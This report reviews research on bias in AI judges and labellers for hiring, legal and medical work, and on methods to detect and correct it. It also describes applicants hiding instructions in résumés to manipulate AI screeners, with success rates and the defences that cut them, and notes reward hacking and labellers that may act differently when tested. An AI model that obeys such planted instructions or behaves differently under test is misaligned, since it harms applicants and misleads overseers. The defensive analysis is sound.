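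## What could go wrong in hiring and legal work?

In hiring, an AI judge may favour AI-written applications, penalise applicants for their dialect or age, and make the same mistakes as other companies' AI judges, so that the same applicant is rejected everywhere. Researchers know less about legal work, where most studies test how models decide cases rather than how they judge legal advice. As in medicine, these studies tested models as evaluators or decision-makers and did not train other models on the verdicts.

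### Applicants who write their own résumés

Many applicants now write their résumés with a language model, and many employers use one to sort them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested what happens when both sides use the same model. The study started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of ordinary length. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and picked the one it judged stronger.

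Both summaries described the same person, so a better candidate couldn't explain the choice, but better writing could. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a regression that adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. If $b$ is the effect of authorship that remains, then

$$\text{self-preference}=\frac{e^{b}}{1+e^{b}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{b}}$$

A model's self-preference score is the chance that it picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one. The five larger models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time when measured quality is equal. Smaller models had a weaker preference, and the smallest had none.

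As a second check, 18 paid annotators compared summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models tested this way tended to choose their own summary even when the annotators thought the applicant's was better.

"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name, because the models favoured their own summaries much less when the alternative came from another model. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two competitors by 12 and 15.5 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Measured against the annotators' choices, no model significantly favoured its own summaries over another model's. Much of the effect may be a general preference for AI text, which Pakull and colleagues also suspected when judges in Essen favoured AI-written discharge summaries.

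Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered with both versions of their résumé, and a model chose four of the ten résumés. The versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in those such as agriculture. Elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for percentage-point gaps, and if it does so here, the relative advantage is even larger. But real applicants don't compete against a second version of themselves, so the simulation can't predict the effect in an actual pool.

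The immediate losers are people who write their own résumés. The study did not record their age, income or first language, so we don't know which groups they belong to. Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access to the right model could widen existing inequalities. A free assistant may also narrow them by helping applicants who write poor English. Employers lose too if they pass over strong candidates because of their writing style.

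The experiment closely resembles preference labelling, so a screening tool trained on such preferences could learn to favour AI-written applications, even if its developer didn't intend to reward style.

### Do models notice real qualifications?

An employer could accept some quirks of style if the model reliably found the better candidate. Real hiring data can't easily show whether it does, because nobody knows for certain who the better candidate was. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore created pairs of résumés in which the better one was known. They took 186 job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of these qualifications, or added one to three that the employer preferred but did not require. A model should always choose the résumé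 with more relevant qualifications. For a second test, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications, in which case a model should decline to choose.

The table shows six of the nine models. The ranges reflect whether Claude or Gemini wrote the résumés, and the last column covers only software jobs.

| Model | Picks the better candidate: one qualification differs | Picks the better candidate: three differ | Declines to choose between equals |
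|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Most models detected large differences between candidates but missed some small ones. When they made errors, they usually chose neither candidate, and the typical model chose the weaker one in only 7% of its errors. Accuracy was 9 points lower on average on a set of real résumés from the online forum Reddit.

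The second test matters more for training. Some models chose between equal candidates and invented a reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. An AI labeller often can't decline to choose, so its labels for equal candidates will reflect any irrelevant preference it has.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same approach to compare ways of asking a model for a verdict. They built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and 15 experts in those fields reviewed the job requirements and the intended ranking. Four open-weight models then judged the résumés in six formats.

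Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, while yes-or-no decisions often stayed the same. When three required qualifications were removed from one software engineer's résumé, its average score from MiniMax-M3 fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. When the models checked a list of qualifications one by one, they reliably noticed added ones but were much worse at noticing that a required one was missing, with detection rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *MetaRubric* found the same kind of false credit in medical grading. Such errors would reward a policy trained on this feedback for qualifications or advice that aren't there.

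Position bias returned when the models compared résumés in pairs, the usual format for preference labels. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

Applicants can also try to manipulate the judge by hiding instructions in a résumé. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, these instructions succeeded about 96% of the time. Adding clear permission rules and marking the résumé as separate from the employer's instructions cut this to below 6%. The remaining failures resemble reward hacking, except that the applicant, rather than the policy, exploits the fault.

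### Names, dialect and age

Several earlier audits found that models disadvantaged women or Black applicants. Newer results are often null or point the other way.

Castleman and colleagues signalled race and gender through names or, more explicitly, through awards from groups such as associations of Black professionals. When equally qualified candidates had the explicit signals, models wrongly picked the white man in 14% of cases and the other candidates in 24% on average. When the models had to choose, they selected white men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. When one candidate was better qualified, error rates were similar for all groups. The signals therefore seem to matter mainly in close decisions, where strong optimisation can also turn a slight preference into a large gap.

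Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting. Scores did differ in some individual cases. One weakened résumé scored 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", though the full version had scored 85 under both. But the team picked out such cases afterwards, and some favoured the protected group, so they may reflect instability rather than bias.

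A model can pass a test for name bias and still be strongly biased against dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed only the person's name, and the other presented the same self-introduction in standard English and in African American Language (AAL).

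| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable, Black name instead of white | +3 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable, Arab name instead of white | +8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable, AAL instead of standard English | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Sounds professional, AAL instead of standard English | −77 | 19 of 19 |

Törnberg suggests that developers trained models against the form of discrimination that is easiest to audit, overcorrected, and left the less visible form alone. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The dialect result rests on 15 constructed introductions, and many applicants would switch to standard English for a formal application, so it is more relevant to recorded interviews, chat-based screening and messages to recruiters. Beyond hiring, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as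 less self-disciplined.

Age may be a larger problem than race or gender in current screening. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten developers, each before and after *post-training*, the stage that includes imitating good answers and learning from feedback. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year. The models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. After post-training, they were 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose applicants aged 45 to 58 than before it, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction.

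This fits Le Jeune and colleagues' finding that AI judges rated age stereotypes as less harmful than people did, but it doesn't show that AI feedback caused the shift. In the one model family with intermediate versions available, the age bias appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Some of the gap may also arise because the older applicants have earlier graduation dates but the same work history, which could make them look slower to advance.

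### One applicant, rejected everywhere

A biased recruiter does limited damage if the next employer judges differently. Suppose five employers use different screening tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, the share of suitable applicants that all five reject is

$$0.2^5=0.00032\approx0.03\%$$

If the tools share all their errors, the share is 20%. Many cases will lie in between. If the tools reach one common verdict on a fraction $s$ of applicants and judge the rest independently, it is

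$$0.2\,s+0.00032\,(1-s)$$

With $s$ at one half, all five tools reject about 10% of suitable applicants, roughly 300 times as many as with independent errors.

Each tool is equally accurate in all three cases, and the average applicant is wrongly rejected one time in five. Shared errors only concentrate the wrongful rejections on the same people, so an employer that checks its own tool would see nothing unusual.

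Models share errors to a considerable degree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This correlation can't be used as $s$, because it measures errors in ratings rather than shared rejections, and the human ratings are themselves subjective.

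More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models will therefore not automatically bring more variety.

Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 employers with the same vacancy, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the 20% figure doesn't measure wrongful exclusion.

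Bone and colleagues found that post-training increases this kind of exclusion. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the alternative more than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Much of the increase came from models agreeing on qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But post-trained models excluded older applicants more often than younger ones, at average rates of 20.1% and 14.5%.

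Shared models may be less harmful than these figures imply, because employers still have posts to fill and a rejection of one person usually means an offer to another. When Kim and colleagues added this to their simulation, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all employers used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which helps people who can't apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about seven times as likely with random hiring, but only about twice as likely with a single shared model. These benefits don't reach someone whom the shared model consistently underrates, and if that happens more often to older people, a better average match doesn't make up for it.

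A shared AI labeller is one plausible source of correlated errors. If several developers buy labels from the same model, or use it to score their policies, training rewards the same mistakes in each policy. Neither study isolated this cause. A study that did would train policies from several base models, some on labels from one shared labeller and others on labels from different labellers, and compare how often the policies reject the same applicants.

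### Dialect in hypothetical trials

The best-known evidence of group bias in legal judgements concerns models that are now old. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to an early GPT-4, on invented trials. The only evidence was a short text by the defendant, unrelated to the crime, in either African American Language (AAL) or standard English. The models convicted the AAL speaker in 68.7% of cases and the standard English speaker in 62.1%. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAL speakers and 22.8% for standard English speakers.

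No court decides cases this way, so the figures don't estimate how often an AI system would convict someone unjustly. But they show that dialect alone can change a verdict, even when race isn't mentioned.

The paper's findings on training matter more here. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They examined which adjectives each model associated with African Americans when the prompt named the group, and with AAL speakers when it gave only their words. Human raters had scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

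| Kind of prejudice | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Open (the prompt names the group) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Hidden (the prompt shows only the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Open associations became much more positive, while the small change in hidden ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues explain that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. AI feedback could leave the same gap, because a labeller with the same hidden associations would probably not penalise them. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models judge text in AAL less accurately. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes these findings together as a bias throughout the training process.

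Later studies confirm the hidden bias in newer models but make its contrast with open prejudice less clear. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the AAL tweets worse, and the gap widened when both tweets appeared together, with an average effect 52% larger for DeepSeek-V3. Some other Llama models showed less bias in this format than the Llama model in the main test, so the increase may not be universal. Stating which tweet was in AAL made the side-by-side bias worse in two of the models, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more positive associations when race was explicit. These results don't flatly contradict each other, because the newer study named the dialect rather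 than the speaker's race.

In ordinary preference labelling, the two responses answer the same prompt, so the user's dialect does not differ between them. The extra bias therefore matters most when a labeller compares two people's own words, such as two applicants' interview answers or two witnesses' statements. No later study appears to have repeated the hypothetical trials with 2026 models.

### Sentencing and legal reasoning

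In a larger test, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one detail at a time in 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. Some details concerned the defendant or victim, such as sex or ethnicity, and others the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial. Legal experts removed combinations in which the detail could properly affect the sentence, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models then proposed prison sentences.

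The team separated three faults. A model is *inconsistent* if its sentence changes with the irrelevant detail, and *biased* if the changes go systematically in one direction. It has *imbalanced inaccuracy* if its sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. In the paper's example, a model gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence for both was 150. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for men and women, so comparing accuracy between the groups would not reveal the bias.

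All three faults were widespread, and bias was strongest for demographic details. Models that proposed sentences closer to the real ones were more biased. They may be reproducing patterns in past judgments, but this is a guess. A model's size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference, so there is little reason to expect models to be fairer just because they are newer. However, all the cases came from one legal system, and proposing a sentence is a different task from judging someone else's legal answer.

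*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were modestly fairer than human judges on some biases. But results varied between models and between runs, and the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to see victims as morally better people.

The most relevant development for training is expert rubrics for law. *PRBench* (2025) contains more than 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with over 19,000 criteria written by professionals. On these tasks, models often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Developers could use such criteria as rewards, as they have done with HealthBench. But an AI judge may not apply a lawyer's criteria as a lawyer would. In medicine, AI judges' agreement with experts ranged from very good to poor depending on the task, and researchers appear to have studied agreement with lawyers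 far less.

There is even less evidence on group bias in this kind of judging. No one appears to have published a test in which an AI judge compares two answers to a legal question, then compares them again with only the client's race or dialect changed, to see whether it now prefers the other answer.

Nobody has measured the possible harm, but a hypothetical eviction case illustrates it. Two tenants with the same defence against eviction ask a legal assistant for help, one in standard English and the other in AAL. Contesting the case and negotiating a date to leave are both defensible. If the labeller associates AAL with being less educated, as the models in Törnberg's study did, it may favour advice to negotiate more often for the second tenant. A policy trained on those labels could then steer tenants who write in AAL away from a defence that might have kept them in their homes.

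## How can bias in an AI labeller be detected?

Detecting bias in an AI labeller takes several tests, because a labeller can pass one and fail another. Changing one detail of a case shows whether that detail affects the verdict. Comparing the labeller's verdicts with those of experts, separately for each group, shows which groups it judges less accurately. Deliberately inserting unfair answers shows whether it detects them. Reading the labeller's explanations is easier than running these tests, but much less reliable.

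### Changing one detail

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes only a detail that shouldn't matter, runs the labeller on both versions and counts the changed verdicts. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to reward models trained on human preferences, but the method works for any labeller. In the paper's main case, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of comments from Reddit's legal advice forum, treating the comment with more upvotes as the better answer. The model picked the better answer in 79% of unaltered pairs.

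The team then put a short sentence, such as "I am a woman.", in front of the answers and took two measurements. The first pits an answer against itself. If $w(p_1,p_2)$ is how often the model prefers an answer with prefix $p_1$ to the same answer with prefix $p_2$, the *winrate deviation* is

$$\omega(p_1,p_2)=w(p_1,p_2)-0.5$$

A model that ignores the prefixes should score about zero. The second measurement puts $p_1$ on the better answer and $p_2$ on the worse one, and records the change in accuracy:

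$$\alpha(p_1,p_2)=\mathrm{acc}(p_1,p_2)-\mathrm{acc}(\text{none},\text{none})$$

| Prefix A | Prefix B | Same answer: A preferred to B | Accuracy change with A on the worse answer and B on the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% | −18.0 points |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% | −3.7 points |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% | −9.2 points |
| "I am black." | None | 99.4% | −15.2 points |
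| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% | −10.2 points |

The third column shows how consistent a preference is, not how strong, because even a tiny advantage in score wins every time when the two answers are otherwise identical. The last column shows how often the prefix outweighs a real difference in quality. On a forum about human resources, putting "I am a man." on the better answer and "I am a woman." on the worse one cut accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

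As in JudgeBiasBench, comparing a remark with no remark also measures any general preference for personal remarks, so comparing "woman" with "man" gives better evidence of bias. Models trained on Reddit's human-written answers preferred almost any prefix to none, while those trained on Anthropic's machine-written answers tended to prefer no prefix.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes don't resemble the way users write or the way developers collect preference data. The prefixes also describe the person giving the advice, while a hospital or law firm needs to know whether the labeller's preference changes with the patient or client. To test that, the tester puts the client's race in the prompt, changes it while keeping the same two responses, and checks whether the labeller still prefers the same one.

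Such a test is more realistic when it uses real documents. Hu and colleagues found the sentences in Chinese judgments that stated a fact such as the defendant's sex, then changed that fact and as little else as possible. They gave the model each version in a separate query so it couldn't compare them.

### Noise and direction

Some verdicts that change when a name is swapped reflect a model's instability rather than bias. To measure this instability, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, changed only punctuation or replaced a single word with a synonym, and about 5% of decisions changed. Swapping names and other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models and ten fields, including hiring, health care and law, so the test found no demographic effect beyond the models' instability.

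Swapping a prestigious source for a modest one changed 5.8% of decisions on average, barely above the noise, but 10.9% in hiring and 22.6% in finance. A tester who changed only names would have missed these differences. The results have limited precision because each model judged only ten pairs for each combination of field and type of change. Using one noise level for all models is also crude, because the steadiest models changed only about 1% of their decisions in the whole experiment.

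When a labeller's ratings change with a person's sex, the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency department cases, each in a male and a female version. Switching the sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of ratings, depending on the model, compared with about 0.4% in a test-retest check. Nemotron 3 Super changed the most ratings, but almost evenly in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. Counting changes alone would rank Nemotron as the worst model, although DeepSeek had the clearest bias against women.

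A counterfactual test meant to change one detail may change two. Young and Matthews changed the patient's first name along with the stated gender. When they changed only the gender, the bias against women disappeared in Gemini 3 Flash but remained in DeepSeek, at 1.57 to 1. With proper controls for noise, a counterfactual test can show that a change caused a different verdict but, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out, not why the model responded to it.

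### When the verdict should change

A labeller is sometimes right to change its verdict when a detail about the person changes. A patient's sex matters if pregnancy could be causing her pain, so Young and Matthews left obstetric cases out of their test and 22 other sex-linked cases out of the paired comparison. A labeller that ignored such details would give dangerous advice but look perfectly fair in a naive counterfactual test.

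The law also treats some groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a US clothing store that bans its employees from wearing headwear. The store can ban a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. A synagogue hiring an executive director can restrict its search to Reform Jews, which most employers could not do. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the team reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

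Wang and colleagues therefore wrote some questions where the groups call for different answers and some where they don't. One score measures how often a model recognises a difference that matters, and the other measures whether it avoids drawing distinctions where it shouldn't. A labeller needs to be tested on both kinds of question, because a model that treats everyone alike fails on the first score and one that draws distinctions everywhere fails on the second.

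Someone still has to decide which cases belong to which kind. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), raters first consider whether the ideal answers to two versions of a medical question should differ, then assess the actual answers. For law, the decision depends on the country and the date. Wang and colleagues based their legal questions on US law at the end of 2024, so some of the answers they treat as correct may already be out of date.

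### Agreement group by group

Counterfactual tests compare a labeller's verdicts only with each other, so they can't show which of two verdicts is right, or whether the labeller is bad at judging the cases that one group tends to bring. To find out, the tester needs expert reference labels and has to calculate the labeller's agreement with them separately for each group.

Suppose a labeller and a panel of doctors judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, 900 for patients who write in standard English and 100 for patients who write in a dialect:

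| Patients | Cases | Labeller agrees with doctors | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 900 | 828 | 92% | 72 |
| Dialect | 100 | 72 | 72% | 28 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 100 |

The labeller is wrong three and a half times as often for the smaller group, which the overall figure of 90% does not show. Improving the labeller only for the larger group would raise the overall figure and widen the gap between the groups. The comparison of English and Kinyarwanda answers in the Rwandan study was a test of this kind.

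The agreement rate doesn't show which way the labeller errs. If the 28 disagreements are random, they weaken the training signal for dialect speakers, but if the labeller chose the less urgent advice in 25 of them, those labels would teach the policy to undertreat these patients. Equal agreement rates across groups can also hide a bias, as equal inaccuracy did in Hu and colleagues' sentencing example. The tester should therefore also count which response the labeller preferred in each disagreement.

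Group-wise and counterfactual tests can give opposite results for the same model. DeepSeek more often gave the less urgent rating to the female version of a case, but Young and Matthews found that men and women it had given the same rating were admitted to hospital at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.013. The counterfactual test compares each patient with a copy whose sex has been changed, while the group-wise test compares different patients, so neither can replace the other.

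The result also depends on who supplies the reference labels. In one set of medical answers that Pfohl and colleagues studied, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and health equity specialists in 22.0%. In a larger set, the two groups reported similar rates. A labeller could therefore agree well with physicians but miss bias that the specialists would have noticed.

### Planting known faults

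Natural samples may contain too few unfair answers to test whether a labeller notices them. On ordinary health questions, the equity specialists found bias in only 3% of one model's answers, so a judge that always answered "no bias" would have agreed with them 97% of the time.

In a planted-fault test, the tester makes a fair answer unfair in a known way, then checks whether the labeller prefers the original to the altered version. Pfohl and colleagues describe six kinds of bias that could serve as models for these faults. An altered answer might repeat a derogatory stereotype from the question or give one group poorer information about malaria. A labeller that can't tell the two versions apart will choose the fair one about half the time.

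Testing the AI judges in Rwanda on answers for which the tester already knows the correct verdict would help show whether they missed real bias when they gave nearly every answer a perfect score.

The test also needs harmless edits as a control. Suppose a labeller marks down 150 of 200 answers with a planted stereotype, but also 140 of 200 answers to which the tester added a harmless, irrelevant sentence. It may only be reacting to clumsy editing. The control would also catch a labeller that reports bias everywhere, as the judges in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* tended to do with noisy text.

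Researchers have used the method more to study missing information, as in *MetaRubric*, than to study unfairness. Kumar and colleagues' second measurement was similar, but they added an irrelevant remark to an answer that was already worse.

Planting faults in answers tests only whether a labeller catches the faults someone thought to plant, which are likely to be cruder than natural ones. Some unfairness can't be planted in a single answer. For example, advice to a patient may be defensible on its own and unfair only because a wealthier patient with the same symptoms would get a scan.

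### What explanations leave out

Developers can ask a labeller to give reasons, but an auditor who searched them for prejudice would find little, as the label-swapping experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues shows.

Averaged over all judges and labels, the swap moved the share of verdicts for the first response by about 18 percentage points on factual questions and 23 on creative writing, yet the judges' reasons seldom mentioned the labels. Individual results show that a label's effect and its mention in the reasons can come apart in both directions:

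| Judge | Label | Task | Shift in verdicts | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Creative writing | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual questions | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual questions | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual questions | 3 points | 46% |

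Claude 3 Haiku's stated reasons showed no trace of its strongest bias. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity in its reasons, which might have led an auditor to suspect racial bias, but the ethnicity label hardly affected its overall choices. A suspicious explanation is therefore a good reason to run a counterfactual test, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a labeller is unbiased.

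The experiment used only 100 pairs for each task and label, and the judges are now old. It also measured net change, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The small effects for gender and ethnicity rule out a strong, consistent preference in these judges, but not a preference that varied from case to case.

### Using one judge to test another

Researchers can count changed verdicts without an outside judge, but they need one to assess free text, and they often use another language model. If that model has the same blind spot as the one being tested, the measured bias will be too low.

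*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models photographs of 1,505 faces and asked 69 questions about hiring, law and health care. It fixed the correct answers to the 38 multiple-choice questions in advance, often as "Cannot tell", since a face doesn't reveal whether someone is qualified or in pain. For the 31 open-ended questions, an off-the-shelf LLM judge decided whether each answer was biased. The judge flagged 1.8% of the answers from GPT-5.2 and 21.9% of those from CogVLM.

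The open-ended rates depend on what the judge counts as bias. Some questions asked the models to name visual cues that an observer might misread as a threat, so a model that followed the instructions could appear prejudiced. In hiring, the judge flagged 21.5% of answers about older people and 15.8% of answers about younger ones. The true gap could be larger, because language models tend to underrate the harm of age stereotypes, or smaller, if the judge flags answers just for mentioning age. Khazaie and colleagues list their reliance on an LLM judge as a limitation and report no human check of its verdicts.

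The multiple-choice results avoid this problem. Llama 3.2 Vision assigned people an unsupported role or status on 99% of the relevant questions, with a gap between groups of only 0.7 points. A comparison between groups alone would have missed this error because it was almost equally common in every group. A gap that is small in percentage points can also be large in relative terms. One model gave an unfavourable health care label to 0.1% of Asian people and 0.9% of Black people, a ninefold difference.

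An AI labeller is easier to trust if its task is narrow and people have checked its work. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 cases, each with two equally qualified people, and asked who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified each reply as favouring one person, the other or neither, and didn't have to decide whether the reply was prejudiced.

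In the study by Bhargava and colleagues, one of the researchers classified 720 replies without seeing the AI judge's labels and agreed with 98.8% of them. In another check of 720 replies, GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company than the judge, agreed with it on 99.2%. The human check is stronger evidence than agreement between two AI judges, since the judges in Rwanda agreed with one another more than with clinicians. However, Bhargava and colleagues concede that the researcher knew the study's hypotheses.

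The team also reran the six tested models, though not the judge, with the two people in reverse order. In hiring, they scored choices from +1, always for the candidate from the historically privileged group, to −1, always for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when that candidate came second. Half the sum gives the effect of the group, and half the difference gives the effect of position:

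$$\frac{0.68+(-0.91)}{2}\approx-0.11 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.68-(-0.91)}{2}\approx0.80$$

The model mostly chose whichever candidate came first, with a slight preference for the less privileged group. The first run alone would wrongly have suggested a strong bias towards privileged candidates. All six models favoured the first candidate when they had to choose, so testing only one order would have given a misleading result even with a perfect judge.

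### What the tests miss

Testers find bias only against the groups they examine. Bhargava and colleagues covered race, gender, class and age, but not disability, religion or sexual orientation. FairLens used only two genders and put people of many backgrounds into one category, "Other". Group-wise agreement is also hard to measure because patient records and client files often don't include the relevant trait.

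Bias against people with a particular combination of traits is even harder to detect. Young and Matthews describe an earlier study of commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph, which found error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. FairLens has 30 possible combinations of two genders, five racial categories and three age bands. Its 1,505 photographs include 110 older people and 83 people in the "Other" racial category. If age and race were unrelated in the sample, only about six people would belong to both groups, too few to draw conclusions about them. Bhargava and colleagues compared people who differed in several traits at once, which is more realistic, but their design can't separate the effect of each trait.

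A labeller may also react to a proxy, a detail that correlates with group membership, as Törnberg's models did with dialect. Postcodes can indicate race or income. Earlier work cited by Young and Matthews found that medication names and the wording of a complaint can reveal a patient's group even after the explicit details are removed. A tester can change these proxies too, but only after suspecting that they matter.

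Finally, a labeller might detect that it is being tested and respond differently. Ordinary preference data rarely states the author's ethnicity, and a model that has learned to be careful about race may be more careful when ethnicity is stated. That could explain why Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity without favouring either group overall, but the model may instead have treated the label as irrelevant. Testers can make detection less likely by altering real cases as little as possible and mixing them into the labeller's normal work.

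## Can the labeller or the training method be made fairer?

Developers can make an AI labeller less sensitive to order, length and tone, and some changes to training have produced better medical answers. Other methods have narrowed gaps between groups of people, but mostly in tests that did not train a policy. A correction can also shift a bias onto another feature instead of removing it, and the usual tests of a labeller can't detect this.

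### Cheap remedies

Position bias has the simplest remedy, which is to show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a fair judge would give answer A a 60% chance of being better, but the actual judge adds 15 percentage points to whichever answer comes first. It gives A 75% in one order and 45% in the other, which averages to 60%. The method works if coming first helps both answers equally, and it doubles the number of judgements. If the judge only names a winner, a verdict that reverses with the order becomes a tie. Many labels from the summary judges that reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts would therefore carry no information.

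Averaging does little to reduce a bias that depends on the answer itself. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compares averaging with a correction based on human labels. On a large set of safety-related prompts, the judge's confidence had a length-related error of 19.2% after averaging and 5.6% after the correction.

Deleting names and other identity details also takes little effort. It works if the details are irrelevant and nothing else in the text reveals them, but both conditions often fail. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) cites De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that programs trained to predict people's occupations from online biographies showed gender bias even without names and pronouns. An applicant's dialect would also remain after such editing. In medicine, a labeller that isn't given a patient's sex may approve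 dangerous advice. And a developer who permanently deletes the details can no longer check how well the labeller agrees with experts for each group.

Specific yes-or-no criteria take more work to write, but AI judges have tended to match physicians better on them than on broad ratings. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in using them as a training signal. The usual rubric score measures *recall*, the share of the required content that an answer includes, so it barely penalises false or unnecessary additions. The paper therefore adds *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary.

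An AI grader first matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Every criterion is worth one credit, split equally among the matching sentences, so repetition earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. With $P$ for precision, $R$ for recall and $b$ for the relative weight of recall, the reward is

$$r=\frac{(1+b^2)\,P\,R}{b^2P+R}$$

With $b=1$, a 20-sentence answer that meets 90% of the criteria but has only eight correct and necessary sentences scores 0.55. Deleting ten of the other twelve sentences raises the score to 0.85.

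Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, rewarding either recall alone or both recall and precision. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the untrained one, without seeing the rubrics. The model trained for recall alone won 10.6% of these comparisons on the medical test set and 22.1% on HealthBench. The model trained for both won 68.0% and 74.1%. The method needs extra grading and a grader that knows the medical facts. The graders considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary. The evaluation covered completeness, precision, overall preference and length, but not bias against groups.

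### Training a judge on biased examples

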